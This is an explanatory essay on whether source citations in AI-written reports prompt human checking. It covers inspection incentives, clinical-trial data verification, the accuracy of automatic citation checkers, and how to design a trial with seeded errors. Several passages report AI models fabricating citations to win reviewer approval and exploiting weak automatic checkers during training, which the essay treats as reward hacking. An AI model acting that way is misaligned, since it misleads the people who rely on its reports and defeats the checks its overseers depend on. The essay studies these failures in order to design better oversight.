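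Heavier penalties can also make inspectors relax. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game in which the inspector responds to incentives too. If the writer is always careful, inspecting is a waste of time, and if nobody inspects, carelessness pays. In equilibrium, each player mixes the two options in proportions that leave the other with no reason to change:

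share of work done carefully = (c − a)/(c + f)

share of work inspected = g/p

Here c is the inspector's reward for catching bad work, a is the loss from carrying out an inspection, f is the loss from a false alarm, g is what the writer gains from carelessness, and p is how much worse it is for the writer to fail an inspection than to pass.

Suppose c = 10, a = 1, f = 0, g = 1 and p = 10. The writer is then careful 90% of the time, and the inspector checks 10% of the work. Doubling the penalty p halves the share checked to 5%, but the writer is still careful 90% of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection instead makes the writer careful 95% of the time, and the inspector still checks 10% of the work.

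This is the strongest theoretical argument for attaching sources even if few people open them. Sources make inspection easier, which in this model improves the work even if the checking rate stays at 10%. A low checking rate therefore doesn't by itself show that sources have failed. However, the model assumes that inspectors gain something from each error they catch, and peer reviewers mostly don't. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues also note that the equilibrium is generally unstable, so real writers and inspectors may never settle there.

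### When the writer is an AI system

The possibility of being checked does not make a language model more careful. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, argues that people and institutions behave responsibly partly because misconduct affects their future, and that current AI agents cannot be held accountable in this way. If a reviewer finds a bad source and fixes the sentence without reporting the error, the model will make the same mistake again.

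Detected failures can improve later reports in three ways. The developer can use them in training, customers can switch to a system that fails less often, or the law can make the operator pay for them. Having to pay gives the operator a reason to check or to demand a better model. All three require someone to record the failures and pass them on.

Training a model on detected failures can reduce its errors. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues trained a small coding model alongside a second model that tried to write tests the code would fail, and kept adjusting the rewards for both. Wrong solutions fell from 62% of the coding model's responses to 29%, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate set of problems, the model again gave fewer wrong solutions, but it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems than a version trained with a simple fixed reward. The experiment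 used only one training run per method, and software can test code much more easily than it can test whether a source supports a statement.

Feedback from people who don't open the sources could make fabrication more common. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) gave 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had gone through the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, but did not consistently increase it in models without that training.

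Naboulsi then built a scorer that used only surface features of the citations and had no information about whether the cited works existed. It ranked the answers of the more fully trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. An evaluator who counts sources without opening them would therefore reward the models that fabricate more. This does not prove that such rewards caused the fabrication, because the study did not vary the rewards during training and the models may have been following the instruction to cite something.

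Developers can use an automatic checker during training instead, but the model may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with another language model checking each answer against a list of requirements. They then measured how often three stronger models all rejected a requirement that the checker had newly accepted as met. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

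In about a fifth of the wrongly accepted cases, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the precise point required. A citation checker with the same weakness would accept many of the pages research agents cite that are relevant but do not support the statement.

A model can also exploit a simple reward for citations by citing everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a training method meant to prevent this. A language model scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and deducts points for irrelevant documents.

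### Compulsory checking in clinical trials

In medicine, some people are required to compare statements with their sources. In source data verification, monitors compare the data recorded for a clinical trial with the patients' medical records. Estimates of its share of a trial's costs range from 25% to 40%, according to *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024). The practice shows that professionals will check sources on a large scale when checking is their job, and gives some idea of what they find.

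Full checking often changes little. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues compared the results of a British cancer trial before and after monitors verified the important data for all 533 patients (*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, 2012). The monitors corrected some dates of death and found 29 deaths missing from the original data, but the treatment's estimated effect on survival stayed the same.

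The effect on whether tumours shrank, which depends on how doctors read scans, changed much more. The odds ratio in favour of the new treatment fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two sets of data included different scans. The monitors also failed to identify four ineligible patients, although they were already marked in the original data.

A COVID-19 trial provides the best figures on cost (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*). The trial relied on daily checklists and central monitoring, but a funder later demanded verification. Monitors then compared 340,532 data fields with the medical records and changed 1,234 (0.36%). They corrected the day of recovery for nine patients and added a heart attack and a case of internal bleeding that nobody had recorded. The investigators attributed neither to a trial drug, and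 none of the trial's conclusions changed.

The work took 61,073 hours, or about 11 minutes per field, including travel and meetings. It cost $6.1 million, which is $18 per field and nearly $5,000 per error. The people who ran the trial also wrote the analysis, so they had an interest in showing that their method worked, and the patients whose data the monitors verified were not a random sample. But these limitations probably don't fully explain such a low error rate.

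Other trials have needed similar effort. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that monitors spent 594 days visiting hospitals to verify data from a 486-patient trial. A quality-control check of 7,686 key data points found 36 errors (0.47%), 30 of them in the reporting of patients' serious medical problems.

Regulators no longer expect monitors to check everything. The current guideline from ICH, an international body that sets common standards for drug trials, allows monitors to compare samples of the data with the source records and to adjust the sample size based on earlier findings. But they must still verify that the data identified as most critical match the source records.

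Hamidi and colleagues are wary of reducing source data verification without knowing which errors would be missed. They reviewed 28 articles on its quality and found no absolute measure of its accuracy. Studies had compared monitoring methods with each other but not with the truth, so nobody knows what share of errors even full verification misses.

The case for sampling is weaker for AI reports than for trials. At $18 per check, finding an error costs about $5,000 when 0.36% of items are wrong but $180 when 10% are, and AI systems' sources often fail more than 10% of the time. A wrong date for one patient also hardly affects an average over hundreds, whereas correct statements elsewhere in an AI report don't make up for a wrong dose. ICH's rule on critical data is a sensible model for reviewers, who can check every statement that a decision depends on and sample the rest.

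### Automatic checkers and false alarms

Software can read far more sources than any reviewer, but its usefulness depends on how common errors are. Suppose a checker flags 90% of bad statements and 10% of good ones. These are the results for 1,000 statements:

| | 10% of statements are bad | 1% of statements are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad statements flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Good statements flagged | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
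| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 8% |
| Human checks per error found, looking only at flags | 2 | 12 |
| Human checks per error found, looking at random statements | 10 | 100 |

The checker is equally accurate in both columns, but its flags are much less reliable when errors are rare. So if AI systems improved, any given checker's flags would become less trustworthy. The last two rows show that the checker would still save work, as long as reviewers keep checking flagged statements even when 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms.

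Real checkers that look only at whether a reference is genuine often do worse. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a test from 2,526 references, some real and some with faults such as an invented title, the wrong authors or a dead identifier. This table shows some of their results, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags that are right if 2% of references are faulty |
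|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Searching databases helped GPT-5.1 find faulty references but also led it to flag nearly half of the genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although individual databases often lack real papers. The two-stage system in the last row avoids many of these false flags by sending only the uncertain cases to the language model. But Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed its database program alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

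The test also shows that checkers can fail on new work. GPT-5.1 on its own wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main test and 76% of those in a set of papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which it could not have seen in training. A reviewer who used such a model to check an AI report on recent research would get many false alarms.

Checking whether a source supports a statement is a different task, because the software has to compare meanings. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) gave an AI agent 2,335 claims from three fact-checking collections, each with a packet of evidence. The agent entered each claim in a ledger with a short reason and one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, does not establish it, or is mixed. It sent every claim without full support back to the author.

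The agent sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with a problem (88.5%) and 295 of the 900 supported ones (32.8%). Its verdict was correct for 68% of all claims, but for only 23% (44 of 192) of those with mixed evidence, which are the closest to the partly supported statements common in AI reports.

At these rates, the agent would flag about 15 statements in the 40-statement report, including three or all four of the bad ones. A random sample of 15 would contain one or two. So even with many false alarms, the software would make a reviewer's 45 minutes much more productive. The agent could do worse in practice, because in the test it received the relevant evidence and did not have to find it in a long document. The claims were also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

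A false alarm does more harm when it leads to a penalty. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger point out that each flag is an accusation against a named author, and that most flags would be wrong at realistic error rates. ICLR (2026) found that its automatic reference checker had a significant false positive rate. For example, it flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. So at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references before the conference rejected any, and authors could appeal.

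### Who checks the "verified" badge?

Software that flags bad statements could also mark the others as verified. If 10% of statements are bad before checking, and the evidence ledger performs as it did in the test, about 2% of the statements it passes will still be bad. That is a large improvement, but a reader who takes "verified" literally will expect no bad statements at all. A badge from a reference checker means even less, because it shows only that the cited work exists.

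The developer's own accuracy figure is not enough to judge a badge. GPTZero says its tool for finding fabricated citations is more than 99% accurate (Fortune, 2026). In another test, reported by The Decoder, the tool flagged 1,358 of 2,889 genuine references, so at most 60% of its verdicts in that test were right. The researchers behind the test were promoting their own checker, CiteAudit, and may have counted small errors differently. High accuracy also means little when fabrications are rare, because even a program that passed every reference would be highly accurate.

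A better way to test a badge is to check a random sample of the statements that carry it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad, somebody would have to check about 300 and find nothing wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At three minutes each, this takes 15 hours, which is too long for one report but reasonable for a system that produces thousands.

The checker being tested should not be the one used to train the AI system, because the system may have learned to get past it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes the soundness of a learned checker as "empirical rather than guaranteed". Adding a second checker helps less if both make the same mistakes. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak checker made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the two made almost the same kinds of error.

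Somebody would also have to repeat the test, because its results can change. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026, and the share of genuine references it wrongly flagged rose from 7% to 15%.

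## How could a study measure whether sources lead to checking?

Researchers can test a checking program by giving it statements they know to be good or bad and counting its mistakes. They can test human reviewers the same way, but people behave differently when they know they are being tested. A study of sources also has to separate two effects, because a source both changes how a statement looks and lets the reviewer check it.

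### What the usual measures miss

Surveys cost little to run, but people often misjudge their own habits. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time came within 5% of what their devices had logged. Reviewers know that checking is part of their job, so they also have a reason to overstate how often they do it.

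Logs of hovers and clicks avoid this problem, but a click is weak evidence that a reviewer checked a source, or even doubted the statement. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked citations trusted the answers less. But in Li and Aral's experiment on AI search, people who trusted the results more clicked more and spent less time evaluating them. More clicks could therefore mean either more scepticism or less.

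Time on a page is just as ambiguous. A reviewer who knows a paper well may find the right line in ten seconds, while another may leave the paper open during a phone call without reading it.

Eye-tracking shows where people look, but not what they take in. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. A reviewer could likewise look at the sentence that contradicts a statement without noticing the conflict.

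Ratings of trust or satisfaction can stay high when people check very little. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, students opened few references but were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues cite a search experiment in which people were more satisfied with an AI tool even when it led them to worse decisions.

Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance separately. For a bad statement in an AI report, this means recording whether the reviewer suspects it, opens the source, finds the mismatch and removes the statement.

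The last step needs its own measure because people who notice an error may do nothing about it. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports, one of which contained a sentence that did not belong. For about half the doctors it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and for the rest a finding from an eye examination. Forty-three doctors noticed the sentence, but only one mentioned that they would contact the radiology department about it.

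### Three versions of the same report

A better study would be a randomised trial in which reviewers do their normal work. Suppose teams of analysts review AI-written reports before clients receive them, and each report has 40 statements. The trial could run as follows:

1. Two experts check a set of statements in each report against their sources and keep those that both judge to be supported. These are the known good statements.
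2. The researchers replace a known good statement in some reports with a seeded error.
3. They randomly assign each team to reports with no sources, placebo sources or working sources.
4. Reviewers accept, correct or reject statements as usual, and give a short reason for each correction or rejection.
5. The reviewing software logs every attempt to open a source and every decision.
6. The software restores the original statements before a report leaves the building.

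The experts' check matters because AI reports already contain errors. If a reviewer rejected an error that the researchers had overlooked, the researchers would count that correct decision as a false rejection.

A reviewer's reasons for rejecting a statement show whether the reviewer found the planted fault or was right by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this test on language models auditing another model's recommendations. When the models rejected a planted error, they named the actual fault 98% of the time.

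The logs should also record the order of events, because a count of clicks could make different checking routines look the same. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this for readers who check an article's claims against a dataset. Among 22 participants, some started with the AI's verdict and confirmed it by hand, some inspected the data first and used the AI as a supplement, and others did both in parallel.

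The trial should include three types of seeded error:

- **Missing source:** an unsupported statement has no marker, although the other statements in the placebo and working versions do.
- **Overstated finding:** a statement presents a 4.2-point gain as general, although the source reports it for only one of five test sets.
- **Selective excerpt:** a statement quotes the source word for word but leaves out the next sentence, which withdraws most of the claim.

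The statements are worded identically in all three versions. A reviewer can notice a missing source without opening anything, but usually has to open the source to catch an overstated finding, and to read beyond the quoted words to catch a selective excerpt. If working sources helped reviewers catch overstated findings but not selective excerpts, that would suggest reviewers open sources but stop reading at the first matching words.

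Missing sources may be harder to notice than one might expect. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and in all seven, Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may also have trouble noticing what is absent.

Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes AI systems make. Law and colleagues based theirs on research into common failures of AI data analysis. For a closer match, an organisation could reuse unsupported statements that experts had found in earlier reports by the same AI.

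Here is how the comparison would work, with invented results:

| Version | Share of seeded errors caught |
|---|---|
| No sources | 45% |
| Placebo sources | 40% |
| Working sources | 60% |

Comparing placebo sources with no sources shows the effect of their appearance, which lowers the result by 5 percentage points. Comparing working sources with placebo sources shows the effect of access, which raises it by 20 points. A trial without the placebo group would find only the net gain of 15 points. Its organisers might then assume that sources can't do harm, although reviewers who stopped opening them would do worse than reviewers who had none.

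Li and Aral used a similar design, except that their participants did not have to find errors. They compared valid references, bad references and no references, and found that bad references raised trust as much as valid ones did.

### When a reviewer clicks a placebo

A reviewer who clicks a placebo source will find that it does not open, and may then distrust the rest of the report. That distrust would lead the placebo group to catch more errors, regardless of how the sources look. Excluding the placebo reviewers who clicked would make the comparison worse, because they are probably the most careful in their group, and the group with working sources would still include its careful reviewers.

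One remedy is to disable only the sources that matter for the measurement. In the placebo version, the sources for the seeded errors and for a few known good statements would show a notice that the document is temporarily unavailable, while all the others would open normally. In the working version, a few randomly chosen sources for other statements would show the same notice. Reviewers would then see an occasional failure as an ordinary software fault.

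A failed click can influence the reviewer's decision about that statement, but the researchers can calculate how much this could change the detection rate. Suppose reviewers in the placebo group try to open the source for 12 of 100 seeded errors and catch 33 of the other 88. If they had judged the 12 by appearance alone, they might have caught anywhere from none to all of them, so the detection rate would be between 33% and 45%. The range is wider when reviewers click more often, but appearance then matters less because fewer sources go unopened.

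A drawback of this remedy is that reviewers may trust the disabled sources partly because they opened others and found them accurate. The trial would therefore measure the effect of the sources' appearance in a system that mostly works.

### More suspicious, or better at telling good from bad?

Litvak's best AI reviewer caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. But Litvak did not measure false positives, so we do not know how much of the difference came from some systems objecting more often.

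People differ in the same way. In a study of email fraud, *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants binned 66% of fraudulent emails but also 22% of genuine ones. Participants who handled fraudulent emails better tended to handle genuine ones worse.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell good from bad and the tendency to object. It uses a function called z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Sensitivity, written d′, and response bias, written c, are then

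d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

If d′ is 0, the reviewer rejects good and bad statements equally often. The higher d′ is, the better the reviewer tells them apart. A high c means the reviewer needs strong evidence before rejecting a statement, and a low or negative c means the reviewer objects readily.

Suppose a trial produced these results:

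| | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 45% | 60% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 10% |
| z(detection rate) | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| z(false rejection rate) | −1.64 | −1.28 |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | 0.89 | 0.51 |

Reviewers caught a third more errors with sources attached, but only because they became more suspicious. Their threshold for rejecting a statement (c) fell, while their ability to tell good statements from bad (d′) hardly changed. Their manager might have achieved the same by telling them to be stricter. If the false rejection rate had stayed at 5%, d′ would have risen to 1.9, meaning that reviewers had become better at telling good statements from bad.

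In a report with 36 good statements and four bad ones, these reviewers would catch 2.4 bad statements on average instead of 1.8, but would wrongly reject 3.6 good ones instead of 1.8. The share of correct decisions would fall from 90% to 87%. The change is still worthwhile if missing a bad statement is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which is often true in medicine or law.

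The best level of suspicion also depends on how accurate the AI is. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people should lean towards accepting advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. That model treats acceptance as the response to detect, so its signs are reversed and a negative c means a tendency to accept.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal such shifts. Chen and colleagues found one when they had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, giving them increasingly detailed accounts of how another AI had supposedly checked each one. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations however detailed the account was. But the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most detailed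 one. Two of the five models barely changed. People may react differently, but a trial that counted only the errors caught would miss a similar effect in human reviewers.

The formulas assume that good and bad statements vary equally in how suspicious they look. They also fail when a reviewer catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to replace 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of errors, and 0% with 1/(2N). A reviewer who caught all of 12 seeded errors would then score about 96%. With so few errors, one person's d′ is very rough, so the trial should compare groups.

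### Rare errors and announced tests

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with a shift in c of about 1.8 standard deviations, but d′ did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

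These experiments involved searching images, not reading. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* makes the similar point that fraudulent emails have the advantage when people seldom encounter them.

The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the cases in that work had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. They also gave more false alarms there (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

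By the formulas above, c was 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the laboratory. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Under either explanation, a trial of sources should test reviewers during ordinary work and keep errors about as common as usual.

How many errors the researchers can plant depends on how many the reports already contain. If four of a report's 40 statements are already wrong, planting one more error raises the error rate only from 10% to 12.5%. But if the AI gets just 1% of statements wrong, planting one error per report would raise the rate to 3.5%. Planting one in every fifth report would raise it only to 1.5%.

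Airport software has long inserted pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, and screeners who miss too many must retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these planted items. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, about a third turned out to have visible flaws or unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting fakes. Before a trial of sources, researchers should ask outsiders to try to tell planted errors from natural ones, and rewrite the planted ones if the outsiders succeed.

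Planted targets can also change the behaviour being measured. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. They found more of the rare targets when the researchers added displays that contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was mostly limited to the kind shown in the added displays. The researchers conclude that the added displays work by making targets seem more common.

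Reviewers who learned they had missed an overstated finding might similarly start looking almost only for overstated findings. The researchers should therefore give no feedback until the trial ends. They should also seed no errors in some teams' reports and have experts recheck those reports afterwards. If these teams catch natural errors about as often as the other teams do, the seeded errors have probably not changed how people review.

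Observation alone can change behaviour. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, round-the-clock sensors showed that staff in a Brazilian intensive care unit cleaned their hands on 40% of the occasions when they should have. The rate was 25 to 30 percentage points higher when a human observer was present. Telling people what to look for can also make a test useless. When Kates and colleagues asked people in a pilot to look for the inserted sentence, all of them found it readily, but fewer than half of the unsuspecting doctors did.

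Reviewers may open many sources in the first week because the feature is new, and few by the third month. The trial should therefore run for about 12 weeks, with results for the first two and last four weeks reported separately. Each team should keep the same version throughout, because reviewers who are used to sources that work may carry the habit over to another version.

### Consent and removal

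Planting errors in real work deceives the reviewers and puts the reports' readers at some risk. The two medical studies handled the deception differently. Evans and colleagues had the radiologists' written consent to take part, but did not tell them in advance which cases were planted. Kates and colleagues, with an ethics board's approval, gave the doctors a false reason for the study, then told them the truth and let anyone withhold their answers.

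Advance consent suits a trial that lasts for weeks better. Reviewers could agree that some reports in the next six months may contain test statements and faulty links, without learning which ones or when. This will make them a little more careful at first, but equally so in all three groups. Their managers should not see individual results, because reviewers would then have a strong reason to refuse consent or to reject anything doubtful.

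Removing the planted errors must not depend on anyone's memory. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and blocked them from official interpretation. For AI reports, the reviewing software could keep a list of the planted errors and block the export of a report until it has restored the original text. A second reviewer with working sources should check every report, because clients should not receive worse work when the trial removes the sources. At the end, each reviewer should get a list of the false statements they read, since they may remember some of them as facts.

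### How many reviewers would it take?

Kates and colleagues calculated that they needed 96 doctors for an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 60%. A trial of sources should look for smaller effects and make two comparisons, one to test the effect of the sources' appearance and one to test the effect of access to them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 60%, with a 2.5% significance level for each of the two comparisons, each group needs about

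(2.24 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.15² ≈ 206

independent judgements of seeded errors. But judgements are not independent. A careful reviewer is careful repeatedly, and members of a team share habits, deadlines and a manager. They also talk, which is why the trial assigns whole teams. If one member had placebo sources and another had working ones, they would soon compare notes.

Suppose each team has five reviewers, and each reviewer sees one seeded error a week for 12 weeks, so that a team makes 60 judgements. Suppose also that the correlation is 0.2 between two judgements by the same reviewer and 0.05 between judgements by different members of a team. These are guesses, and a pilot study should replace them. The number of judgements must then increase by a factor of

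1 + 11 × 0.2 + 48 × 0.05 = 5.6

because each judgement has 11 others by the same reviewer and 48 by teammates. Each group needs about 1,150 judgements, or 20 teams. The whole trial needs about 60 teams and 300 reviewers, plus some to allow for dropouts and for the teams without seeded errors.

Few organisations have that many reviewers, so several would have to take part. Even then, the trial could easily miss a small effect of appearance. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points instead of 15 would take about nine times as many people. If a trial with 300 reviewers found no effect of appearance, the true effect could still be as large as about nine percentage points in either direction.

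### What an organisation can measure from its own logs

An organisation that cannot run a trial can still learn a lot from routine records. The simplest measure is the share of statements whose source a reviewer opened before approving the report. Managers should not set targets for this figure, since reviewers could meet them by opening sources without reading them.

A monthly recheck can measure detection without any seeded errors. Suppose reviewers handle 4,000 statements in a month and reject 300. Experts recheck the 300 and find that 240 were bad and 60 were good. They also recheck a random 200 of the 3,700 approved statements and find eight bad ones (4%), which suggests that about 148 bad statements got through. The reviewers' detection rate is then

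240 / (240 + 148) ≈ 62%

They reject 60 of roughly 3,600 good statements, a false rejection rate of 1.7%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of about 0.9. One month's estimate is rough, because eight errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a detection rate from about 46% to 79%. Pooling a year of results would narrow the range considerably.

If two people sometimes review the same report independently, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose one finds 12 bad statements, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's ten, or 60%, so the first reviewer's 12 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 16 and missed about four. The true number is likely to be higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors. Double review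 may also be a better way to catch errors than planting them. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Software faults can serve as small experiments. When the document viewer breaks down for a day, reviewers still see the source markers but can't open the sources, so the markers act as placebos. An organisation can have experts recheck the reports that reviewers approved that day and on the same weekday in the weeks before and after. If reviewers missed about as many errors with working sources as without them, access to the sources probably made little difference.
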